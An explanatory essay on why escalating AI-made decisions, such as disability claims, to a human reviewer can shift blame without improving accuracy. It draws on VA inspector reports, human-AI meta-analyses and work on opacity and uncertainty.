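# Why passing an AI system's decision to a human reviewer can move the blame without improving the decision

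## What happens when an AI system passes a decision to a person?

In human review of AI decisions, a person examines an AI system's output and can approve, change or reject it. Organisations use it where software helps decide who gets a welfare benefit, a loan, a job interview or a medical treatment. Often the software settles the easy cases alone and passes only the doubtful ones to a member of staff, called the reviewer. This handover is called escalation.

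The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It also warns that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes and, as a separate concern, that organisations should not use that person to deflect accountability.

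### A disability claim at 62%

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office uses an AI system to sort disability claims. The system decides a claim alone when its confidence is 80% or higher and passes the rest to caseworkers. It scores one claim "ineligible" with 62% confidence and writes a half-page summary of the claimant's 140-page medical file. The summary omits a letter from a rheumatologist, who wrote that the claimant cannot stand for longer than ten minutes. The letter was badly scanned and the software extracted no text from it, so it did not affect the score either.

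The caseworker has four minutes and sees the score, the summary and two buttons, "Confirm" and "Reverse". She could open the full file, but she might get through only five or six pages, and nothing on the screen shows which ones to read. There is no button for requesting more information from the claimant or the doctor. The summary describes moderate joint pain and no specialist care, which fits "ineligible", so she presses "Confirm". She isn't being careless, because "ineligible" is more likely to be right given what she has seen, and pressing "Reverse" would be a guess.

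When the reviewer clicks to confirm the refusal, the office's database replaces a machine score awaiting review with a decision that carries her name and the time. The refusal letter can now truthfully state that a member of staff considered the claim. But the evidence behind the refusal is the same as it was four minutes earlier. Nobody has read the rheumatologist's letter, and the outcome is the one the system would have produced without a reviewer.

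The caseworker faces inherited opacity, meaning that the decision came to her without the evidence or reasoning she would need to judge the output. She doesn't know about the letter or why the figure was 62 rather than 45 or 75. The letter matters more here, because even a perfect account of how the software weighed the medical text would not tell her about a letter that wasn't in that text.

Passing the decision to the caseworker did move exposure, meaning the blame, discipline or legal liability that a person or organisation faces if the decision proves wrong. Suppose the claimant's lawyer finds the letter six months later. A manager opens the log and sees the caseworker's name. The letter was in a file she could access, so she appears to have missed it. She may now be in what the researcher Madeleine Elish named the moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they had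 little control over.

In December 2021 the benefits arm of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began a project on claims for high blood pressure. Software compiled blood pressure readings and medications from treatment records into a summary sheet, and a human rater then decided the claim. Each sheet carried a note that it did not cover every source and that the rater had to check the others by hand. The VA Office of Inspector General examined 60 of these claims for its report *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023) and found duplicate, incorrect or missing evidence on 28 of the sheets, such as a reading dated 1902 for a veteran born in 1959.

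In another of the 60, the sheet showed two readings, one of them high enough for a larger award. It left out a third reading from the same day, which was in the treatment records and was too low for an increase. The rater apparently used only the two readings on the sheet and granted the increase. The inspectors described this part of the case under the heading "Incorrect action taken by claims processor". The error favoured the veteran, but the case was otherwise very similar because the software omitted a piece of evidence and the inspectors recorded the mistake as the rater's.

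I wouldn't rely too heavily on the case, because the inspectors' overall verdict was more favorable to the raters than that heading.

Sixteen of the 60 claims ended in wrong decisions, which the inspectors traced mainly to the project's guidance for raters. They addressed all four of their recommendations to management. The raters told the inspectors that, despite the note, there was a risk of deciding from the sheet alone. An internal check had reported 100% accuracy for sheets that the inspectors found deficient. The software followed fixed rules, and according to Air Force Times' *VA uses hundreds of AI systems* (2026), the VA's press secretary told Military Times that "AI" is the wrong word for the department's Automated Decision Support system, but the label makes little difference to a rater whose sheet is missing a reading.

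### Which cases reach a person, and when

Escalation is only one of the arrangements called human review. They differ in who starts the review and what the reviewer has to work with.

When a system escalates only selected cases, a rule picks them. The VA handles some claims from the survivors of dead veterans this way. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) describes how software alone grants a claim that meets every rule. Any claim the software cannot grant goes to staff who gather evidence, and then to different staff who weigh it and decide. Unlike in the invented case, this handover changes the evidence.

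Human reviewers can't correct errors in cases the system never hands over. The inspectors estimated that at least 2% of about 8,100 automated grants in one year led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. Some had no medical evidence linking the death to a service-connected disability. Those claims had met the software's rules, so no caseworker had a chance to stop them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues more generally that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence. Its experiment covered one model on one task and did not observe reviewers' decisions. The EDPS adds that a system may register high uncertainty and still not hand over the decision if nobody built a mechanism for doing so.

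Selection by an AI system also affects the cases that do reach a person. US health insurers say AI never denies care. Stacie Sutter, whose company handles billing for hospitals and doctors and so has a side in the dispute, called this technically true in TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. But she said the software approves the straightforward requests and so determines which of the others "enter the denial risk pathway". Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks welfare claims for review, and staff make every decision. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab put the share of reviews that find a payment error at 21%, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. At that rate, about four in five reviews find no error.

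When a person must review every output, rather than a selection, no output goes unreviewed, at least formally. A VA official told a congressional hearing that a trained employee decides every disability claim, FedScoop reported in *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. At the same hearing, Representative Nikki Budzinski complained that the VA punishes staff who miss production standards while giving them unreliable tools. Such review went badly in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. Software compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and staff were formally responsible for validating the resulting debt notices. The EDPS notes that many staff processed the notices without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

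After the decision, the person affected can appeal, and their knowledge of the case is a large advantage. The claimant in the invented case, for example, knows that the rheumatologist wrote a letter. The VA refused most of the claims filed by Randy Leger Diaz, a former Marine, until his attorney asked for a higher-level review. The department then told him that it had made errors in collecting his medical evidence, and he eventually won compensation for some of the rejected claims. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that the VA counted over 66,000 such errors in fiscal year 2021 and over 329,000 in 2026, a period in which it expanded automation. The VA denies that its tool causes errors, and the raw counts don't show whether it does, since more claims and more appeals would also raise them. An appeal doesn't help people who never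 file one.

Monitoring a running system is different again, because the person watches the whole process and steps in when something looks wrong. In the benefits office, this might be a supervisor with a chart of daily refusals. She would notice if refusals doubled one day, but the chart would not show her a single missing letter.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is an early account of why people struggle to supervise automated systems. It deals with chemical plants and similar processes, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. The operator must watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs. But experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half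 an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's more serious irony is that a company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working. If human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear whose answer to accept when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also described the job as "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to keep up the skills that the responsibility requires. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from the World Economic Forum, applies the point about skills to office work, suggesting that a lawyer who spends two years checking AI-drafted contracts may become worse at noticing what a draft leaves out.

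The analogy with a benefits office is limited because a pilot has to decide while the aircraft is flying, whereas a disability claim can usually wait. The caseworker has four minutes because of a staffing decision. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they work without time pressure, so the office could remove part of the difficulty by paying for more time.

### Accuracy and exposure

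Measuring what a reviewer adds requires two rates. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate is the share of the system's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to a wrong answer.

If 100 claims like the invented one are all scored "ineligible" at 62%, and the score is well calibrated, 62 of the outputs are right and 38 are wrong. A caseworker who confirms them all has a catch rate and a wrongful override rate of zero, and the office ends with 62 correct decisions. Another caseworker reverses 19 of the wrong outputs and 19 of the right ones, which gives her a catch rate of 50% and a wrongful override rate of about 31%. She has changed the outcome for 38 people, but the office still ends with 62 correct decisions. If she had reversed the same 19 wrong outputs but only 6 of the right ones, the office would have ended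 with 75.

Official statistics don't always allow this calculation. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) looked at staff who overrode automated warnings and calculator results in disability claims. It estimated that staff made 50,800 overrides in six months of 2024, of which about 5,200, or one in ten, were unwarranted. A wrongful override rate can't be calculated from these figures, because it would require a count of all the correct warnings and results, including those staff accepted, and the inspectors sampled only overrides. The figures don't give a catch rate either. But they suggest that the overrides corrected far more errors than they introduced, which is evidence that human review can improve accuracy.

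Passing a decision to a human reviewer may leave the share of correct decisions unchanged, but it may still move blame or liability to the reviewer. These are best treated as two separate claims.

Moving the blame and failing to improve the decision are separate effects, and either can occur without the other. Suppose the office logs decisions under a team's name and accepts responsibility for them in writing. Its caseworkers confirm every decision in four minutes, so accuracy stays at 62%, but no individual caseworker is exposed to blame. Suppose instead that the caseworker gets an hour, a complete file and the rheumatologist's phone number. She catches half the errors and spoils very few correct decisions, so accuracy rises. But her name is still on every decision, so she is exposed to blame for the errors she missed.

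The two claims also need different evidence. Researchers can test the accuracy claim by counting right and wrong decisions with and without the reviewer. For the exposure claim, they need to look at logs, contracts, disciplinary files and court judgments. They could find that reviewers catch few errors without learning who is held responsible for the ones they miss.

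## When does a second look improve a decision?

A second look improves a set of decisions if the reviewer corrects more wrong outputs than she spoils right ones. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a claimant is eligible, you can work out whether she does from three numbers: the share of wrong outputs she corrects (the catch rate), the share of right outputs she overturns (the wrongful override rate), and the system's accuracy on the cases she sees.

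### Counting corrections and new mistakes

Call the system's accuracy on the reviewed cases *a*, the catch rate *c* and the wrongful override rate *f*. The system gets a share *a* of the cases right, and the reviewer leaves 1 − *f* of those alone. It gets 1 − *a* wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of those. Adding the two groups of correct decisions gives:

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

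Without a reviewer the accuracy would just be *a*. Review therefore helps only if (1 − *a*)*c*, the corrections, exceeds *af*, the new mistakes.

Suppose the benefits office escalates 1,000 claims and the system is right on 70% of them. That leaves 300 wrong outputs, and a caseworker with a catch rate of 15% corrects 45. If she also changes 3% of the 700 right outputs, she spoils 21, and the office ends with 724 correct decisions, or 72.4%. If she changes 7% of them, she spoils 49 and the office ends with 69.6%, slightly worse than with no reviewer at all. The break-even wrongful override rate is 0.045 / 0.70, or about 0.064. (The 15% is an invented figure, and measured catch rates vary a lot between tasks.)

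The break-even point depends heavily on how accurate the system is. If the system is right on 99% of the 1,000 claims, only ten outputs are wrong, and the same caseworker corrects 1.5 of them on average. She makes the results worse overall if she changes more than 1.5 of the 990 right outputs to wrong ones, so the break-even rate is about 0.0015, or one right output in 660.

Reviewing every decision can therefore do harm. Suppose the system decides another 9,000 claims alone with 99% accuracy, and a manager sends those to the caseworker as well. With a catch rate of 15% and a wrongful override rate of 3%, she corrects 13 or 14 of the 90 errors but overturns about 267 right decisions. That is a net loss of about 254 right decisions, compared with a gain of 24 on the escalated claims. A real caseworker would probably overrule a confident system less often than a doubtful one, so 3% is likely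 too high here. But the rate would have to fall by a factor of about twenty before the extra review corrected as many decisions as it got wrong.

The formula counts every error equally, but one kind of error is sometimes worse than the other. If all 1,000 escalated outputs are "ineligible", the caseworker with the 7% override rate gets 45 eligible people their benefits but also makes 49 wrong awards. Accuracy falls by 0.4 points, and many people would still accept that trade. An office that cares more about one kind of error can multiply each side of the comparison by a weight that reflects how serious that side's error is.

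*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives essentially the same condition in a more general setting. It also publishes counts from seven clinical studies, from which *c* and *f* can be calculated. In each study, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. Two of the studies show that the catch rate alone is a poor guide to whether review is worthwhile. Radiologists reading knee scans corrected about 66% of the AI's errors but also overruled about 20% of its correct answers, and accuracy fell from the AI's 80% to 77%. Endoscopists judging colorectal lesions corrected only about 42% of the errors but overruled only about 5.5% of the correct answers, and accuracy rose from the AI's 73% to 80%.

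In four of the seven studies, the final decisions were less accurate than the AI's, and in all four the AI had been more accurate than the clinicians working alone. In the knee study, radiologists lost accuracy mostly by overruling a good system too often. Those who had been wrong when the AI was right switched only about 16% of the time, while those who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer about 91% of the time. These counts, reported by Campagner and colleagues, fit that explanation better than their own, which is that a strong AI may erode people's efforts to correct it, a pattern they call a "dominance trap". The radiologists may have overruled the AI because they had committed themselves to a diagnosis before seeing its answer. A caseworker who sees the score first could easily err in the other direction.

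### What the reviewer can add

A reviewer can correct errors without overturning right answers only if she has some way to tell the two apart. If she sees only what the software computed from the file, her contribution is strictly limited.

Suppose the caseworker sees a label, a score and a summary, and applies some rule to them, such as "reverse any refusal below 60%". The office could make the same decisions without her by computing the label, score and summary from the file and applying her rule. Any such rule is therefore one way of deciding from the file, so it can't do better than the best way of deciding from the file.

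If the file is *x*, the system's output is *g*(*x*) and the reviewer's rule is *d*, her decision is *d*(*g*(*x*)), which is a function of *x*. The argument holds however the office weighs different errors. It also holds if she tosses a coin in doubtful cases, because the office could toss one too. In the ordering named after the statistician David Blackwell, one source of information ranks at least as high as another if it allows results at least as good on every decision problem. The file always ranks at least as high as anything computed from it.

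The comparison is with the best possible rule and assumes that the reviewer sees nothing else, so she can still improve the decision in three ways.

The caseworker can bring new evidence, for example by phoning the rheumatologist or opening the scanned letter that the software couldn't read. Campagner and colleagues use the psychologist Paul Meehl's term "broken leg" for cases where a person rightly overrules a formula. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. People sometimes think they have found such an exception when they haven't, and each of these mistakes adds to *f*.

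Evidence can help even when the software found it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual statements with an AI assistant, on examples where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. Showing them only the evidence and search results raised their accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% on the examples the assistant had judged correctly, and did not lower it on the ones it had judged wrongly. Other forms of help did not raise overall accuracy, because they improved people's accuracy when the assistant was right but reduced it when the assistant was wrong. The gain from showing the evidence came mostly from a lower *f*, which counts as much in the formula as a higher *c*.

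A reviewer who gathers evidence independently of the software can also find errors that the software can't detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. The AI flags suspected payment errors for a person to correct, and in one version staff also give ordinary reviews to unflagged cases. When the simulated AI flagged only 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with flagged cases alone and 25 with ordinary review added. Even if the AI flagged every error it could detect, it would still miss other types. But flagged cases got no ordinary review afterwards, so nobody looked again if the reviewer failed to fix a flagged error. The simulation uses assumed error and correction rates, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how well real staff would do.

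The reviewer may also have relevant knowledge that the system lacks. A caseworker might know that one local clinic writes "moderate" on nearly every form, or how bricklaying affects bad knees, and so infer more from the same file than the software could. General experience with claims is less of an advantage when the software was trained on a hundred thousand old ones.

Finally, she can correct a system that used the file badly. Real software falls short of the best possible rule, sometimes far short. For instance, anyone who checked the VA's 1902 blood pressure reading against the veteran's date of birth could see the mistake. Occasionally she can correct the system from its output alone. If claims scored "ineligible" at 62% turn out to be ineligible only 40% of the time, reversing every one of those decisions would raise accuracy on them to 60% without anyone opening a file. But it would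 be cheaper to fix the software once than to pay someone to correct it claim by claim.

These opportunities exist in practice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compares human judgments with the predictions of several AI models on the same task. The human decisions contained useful information missing from every model's predictions, either because people had information the models lacked or because the models used their own information poorly. Each model also captured at least 20% of the total available information value that the human decisions had left unused. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies similar reasoning to explanations, which can add value only by giving a person information she has not already used.

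### When both make the same mistake

A reviewer's errors are correlated with the system's if she tends to be wrong on the same cases. Suppose again that the system is right on 700 of 1,000 claims, and that a caseworker working alone would be right on 800. If her errors are unrelated to the system's, she is right on 240 of the 300 claims that it gets wrong. But both may rely on the same medical form, which has no question about how long the claimant can stand. Then she might be right on only 100 of those 300, and on all of the other 700.

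Her average accuracy is 80% either way. But at least one of the two is right on 940 claims if their errors are unrelated, and on only 800 if they share errors. Those are the most claims that any method of choosing between their two answers could get right. An office that knows only the two averages can't tell which situation it is in.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how much human and model errors overlap, using more than 420 lay participants and the model GPT-5-mini. The questions covered general knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and spotting deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and a majority vote of the participants was right on 49.9%. If their errors had been unrelated, the majority would have been right and the model wrong on about 15% of questions, but this happened on only 8.9%.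 The majority was right on only around 29% of the questions the model missed, compared with half of all questions.

The best rule for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's did 0.4 percentage points better than the AI alone, but the study was far too small to distinguish that difference from zero.

Some of this overlap arises because certain cases are hard for everyone, and an office that escalates doubtful cases selects for them. Xu and colleagues picked out the questions on which the model was least confident. On these, the participants' accuracy fell to 28.4% and the model's to 37.7%, so people did worse than the model on the questions an office would have handed to them. Part of the fall reflects a different mix of subjects in the smaller set, and experts might have done much better than lay participants recruited online.

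A reviewer's average accuracy can therefore be misleading. A caseworker might be right on 90% of 800 routine claims and 55% of 200 difficult ones, or 83% overall. Suppose the system is right on 62% of the difficult claims, and the office escalates only these difficult claims. A manager who compares 83% with 62% expects a large improvement, but if the caseworker decides the escalated claims on her own, accuracy on them falls from 62% to 55%.

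Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that AI works reliably on common presentations and fails on rare ones, so automating the routine cases would leave clinicians with only the hardest diagnoses. They do not measure this effect, but their argument is similar to Bainbridge's complaint about the tasks that automation leaves to plant operators.

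However, cases that are hard for software are not always hard for people. In two of the deception tests that Xu and colleagues used, human and AI errors overlapped less. People noticed social manipulation and familiar signs of fraud, while the model was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. A person may also be able to read the badly scanned letter, even if software extracts nothing from it. It would help an office to check why its system is unsure before assuming that a person will be less so.

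Shared information can also mislead a reviewer about how much support an answer has. The caseworker might read "moderate joint pain" in a doctor's note and again in the software's summary, and think that two sources agree, when the summary took the phrase from the note. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who neglect such overlap, which it calls λ. For a weak AI, the change in the person's expected loss is proportional to 2λ − 1, so its advice helps if λ is below one half and hurts if λ is above it. When the overlap is high, the AI has to pass a certain level of capability before its advice does more good than harm. The paper compares a person who has AI advice with a person working alone, so its result doesn't show whether adding a reviewer improves on the AI's decisions.

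### What experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

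People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This second comparison gave −0.27 for tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of options, as an approval step does, and +0.19 for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. The +0.19 was based on few results and was not distinguishable from zero.

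Results differed more by whether people or the AI were stronger alone on the task. The combination did better than either alone when people were stronger (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). The second result matters most to an office deciding whether to add a reviewer to a good system, because the alternative is to use the AI alone. But the system is weakest on the claims it escalates, so a caseworker may be stronger on those even if the system is better overall.

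Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. As an illustration, they cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of several tasks. People working alone were better than the AI at classifying bird photographs, and the pair did better still. But people were much worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the pair was less accurate than the AI alone. The explanation is plausible, but Vaccaro and colleagues didn't test it directly in their meta-analysis. Results also varied so widely between experiments that the average poorly predicts the result in any particular office.

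These experiments mostly predate the spread of generative AI, so the 2024 figures are best read as a record of earlier systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a successor by the same team, uses AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. It reports 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). However, only 171 of the results included the AI alone, and the shortfall shrinks to −0.20 without outlying experiments. The team checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage by hand, so some extraction errors may remain.

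Studies in medicine often look more favourable, in large part because of the baseline they use. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a large Swedish trial in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. In a colonoscopy trial, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* reports pooled sensitivity of 79% for clinicians with AI and 66% for those without, although the overall difference in accuracy was not significant. These results are good reasons to give doctors AI, but they don't show what a doctor adds to the AI, because they compare doctors who had AI with doctors who didn't.

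In two trials that also tested the AI alone, it outperformed clinicians who had AI help. Sánchez describes one in which access to GPT-4 barely changed doctors' scores on diagnostic reasoning, while GPT-4 alone scored far higher than doctors with or without it. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, AI suggestions greatly improved clinicians' diagnoses of written kidney disease cases, but GPT-5 alone still did much better.

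| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | Campagner and colleagues |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | Campagner and colleagues |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Diagnostic reasoning (score) | 74% | 92% | 76% | Sánchez |
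| Kidney disease cases (right answer among top three) | 37% | 77% | 58% | *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* |

The human-AI pair beat both the human alone and the AI alone only in the two rows where people were already better than the AI. Six hand-picked examples can't establish a rule, but they match the pooled results from 2024. The medical evidence is thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. Their pooled estimate of diagnostic accuracy came from two of those and was too imprecise to rule out either a large loss or a very large gain. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, adding a clinician did not consistently improve on its results.

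The best reply to the pessimistic reading is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases and never told participants the right answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions with this feedback. In those conditions, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), compared with −0.17 without feedback, although neither figure was clearly different from zero.

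The contrast was sharper where people also saw the AI's explanations (*g* was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it). None of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so other differences between them could explain the contrast. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that test the effect of feedback directly. They also note that feedback helps less when it is late or noisy, which is a problem for a benefits office. A caseworker may wait months to learn that a refusal was wrong, if the claimant appeals at all, and a claimant who wrongly receives a benefit has little reason to appeal.

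## Why does the reviewer often know no more than the system?

Even with prompt feedback, a caseworker would have to judge each new claim from what she can see of it. She can improve on the software's decision only if she sees, or can find out, something the software missed or misused, and her screen often leaves that information out.

### What the screen leaves out

When a summary replaces the original evidence, the reviewer no longer sees that evidence. In the invented disability claim, a half-page summary replaces 140 pages, and nothing in it shows that the software extracted no text from one of them. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "uncertainty laundering" for turning weakly supported outputs into polished documents that no longer show the uncertainty. The paper is a perspective piece without new data, but the disability claim shows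 how this could happen. The summary would read "Moderate joint pain, no specialist care" whether the software extracted text from all 140 pages or only 139.

A caseworker who sees "ineligible, 62%" also isn't shown how the system divided the remaining 38% among the other answers. If the office can make partial awards, almost all of that 38% might be on a partial award, or almost all of it on a full one. A wrong refusal would cost the claimant far more in the second case, but the caseworker sees the same result in both.

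She also doesn't know why the claim reached her, except that 62% is below the office's threshold of 80%. The cause could be an illegible page, an unusual disease or a vague rule, and each would call for different work. A similar gap contributed to the damage at Notre-Dame cathedral in April 2019, which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) discusses as a failure of human review. The detection system sent the monitoring office the word "fire" without the exact location. An employee on his third day phoned a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and more than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. Poor training and a manager who didn't answer his phone also contributed.

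When writers on algorithms call software opaque, they usually mean that people can't see or understand the data and rules behind it or its internal computation. In 2016, Jenna Burrell divided opacity into three kinds, which come from secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the scale of the computation. *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a post by the philosopher John Danaher on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, considers how to remedy each.

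Secrecy should be the easiest cause to fix, because people create it and could end it. A company may hide its method to protect a trade secret, or a government may hide one to stop people from gaming the results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the program's method. It still let judges consider the score, but it required written warnings, told judges to be cautious and barred them from letting the score determine a sentence. A judge who follows these rules still can't tell which scores to be cautious about. Rost argues that anyone with statistical training could assess the program if its owner disclosed it.

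Disclosure alone wouldn't help a judge or caseworker who lacks the technical knowledge to understand what the company released. Danaher suggests teaching programming more widely and having specialist journalists translate for the public. It would cost less for a benefits office to employ one analyst to explain the software to everyone else.

Scale may defeat the analyst as well. A program that learned its rules from millions of examples, each with thousands of properties, can produce useful results by a calculation that nobody is able to follow. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a study of medical AI, lists this kind of opacity as "cognitive mismatch". Danaher's only remedy is to redesign the system so that it doesn't depend on such a calculation. (Whether a generated explanation helps is something that experiments can test.)

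Even if all three kinds were removed, the caseworker would still not see the rheumatologist's letter. Danaher places the problem in the middle step, between data that people mostly know about and results they can see, but in the benefits claim the gap is in the input data.

A definition by Durán and Formanek, quoted in Müller's *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), fits the claim better. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't have access to, and can't survey, all the steps of its justification. An unread letter counts, because it bears on whether the refusal is justified. Time counts too, since she might be able to survey a file in an hour but not in four minutes. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which deals mainly with military AI, similarly argues that a system can be understandable in principle but opaque to its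 users in practice, and that technical ignorance isn't the only reason.

Müller also distinguishes systems that are opaque only to the people they affect, those that are opaque to experts as well, and those that no expert could ever understand. He calls the first kind of opacity "shallow" because the organisation could find out the reasons if it wanted to. The caseworker belongs to the organisation, but she may know as little about the software as the claimant does.

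### Four reasons for a score of 62%

A single score can combine several kinds of doubt, and a person can resolve only some of them.

The rheumatologist's letter could settle the claim, and the caseworker could find out what it says by opening the scan, phoning the doctor or asking the claimant. Researchers often separate "epistemic" uncertainty, which more knowledge would reduce, from "aleatoric" uncertainty, which nothing would. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that for a system that can ask questions, this distinction depends on whether anyone still intends to ask. The benefits software can't phone the doctor, so it can't reduce the uncertainty. A caseworker could if she had a telephone and an hour, but if she has only four minutes and two buttons, she is no better placed than the software.

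The missing evidence is often spoken testimony rather than a document. Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* reproduces British government figures on why tribunals overturned decisions about this disability benefit. Of about 31,600 decisions overturned in the first nine months of 2023, new written evidence accounted for 300 (1%) and oral evidence for 11,800 (37%). A likely reason, given in JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, is that claimants often know best how a condition affects their daily life, while medical evidence shows this only indirectly. A reviewer might therefore learn more by talking to the claimant than by spending longer on the file.

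Sometimes the right decision depends on an outcome that nobody can predict. Suppose the benefit is only for people who will still be unable to stand for long in a year's time, and about half of patients with the claimant's condition recover within the year. A caseworker who reads every page and phones every doctor still won't know which half the claimant belongs to. The office can set a policy on which error it would rather make, or it can grant a temporary award and look again in a year, when the answer will be known. If it passes the claim to a caseworker instead, she becomes responsible for a decision that she can only guess at.

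Sometimes the reviewer knows no more than the system because a rule or value is unclear. The rule might require that a claimant can't stand "for a reasonable period". Two caseworkers could agree that this claimant can stand for ten minutes and still disagree about whether she qualifies. More medical evidence won't settle that. Somebody has to decide what "reasonable" means, and it should be somebody with the authority to make the answer binding, such as a policy team or a tribunal. A caseworker can form a view, but a colleague may form a different one.

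The PIP figures suggest that judgement matters a lot. In 17,500 of the overturned decisions, or 55%, the tribunal reached a different conclusion on substantially the same facts. Disability Rights UK's *7 in 10 PIP appeals won on the same evidence* cites the equivalent figure for 2021, 59%, to reject the department's claim that it loses mainly because claimants bring new evidence. However, oral evidence decided another 32% of the successful appeals that year, and some of it was presumably new to the department. The "same facts" category might also include cases where the first decision-maker had the relevant papers but didn't read them, as in the invented claim. According to Parallel Parliament, the department warned that the data were unpublished and should be treated with caution. The figures also don't separate decisions made with software from others, so they show what goes wrong in disability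 decisions generally.

The claimant might have a disease so rare that it never appeared in the claims from which the software learned. The software's score could then be far too high or too low, even if scores of 62% are reliable on average. A specialist who has treated the disease could probably resolve the doubt. An ordinary caseworker may never have seen it either, although she might still judge the claim by what the claimant can't do, such as stand, whatever the diagnosis. It would be more useful for her to find the right specialist, but to do that she has to know that the doubt comes from the disease being unfamiliar.

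The software could help the caseworker by showing why its answer is uncertain. Kirchhof and colleagues recommend that AI systems report the competing answers, the reason for the uncertainty and the information that could reduce it. "No text extracted from page 87" would be far more useful to her than "62%".

Separating the sources of uncertainty numerically is harder. Kirchhof and colleagues report an experiment in which estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods. Showing a reviewer both estimates would therefore add little to showing one.

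Asking for a distinction that affects the next action may work better. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had AI agents report their confidence in an action separately from their doubt about whether the request was complete, and ask for clarification if that doubt passed a threshold. Half of the test tasks had details removed. In a simulated household, the separate reports raised F1, a measure that penalises both needless questions and missed gaps, by an average of 73% across five models compared with a method that used one confidence number. But shopping for a shirt of unspecified size is much simpler than assessing a disability, and the software can flag a gap only if it has some sign that information is missing.

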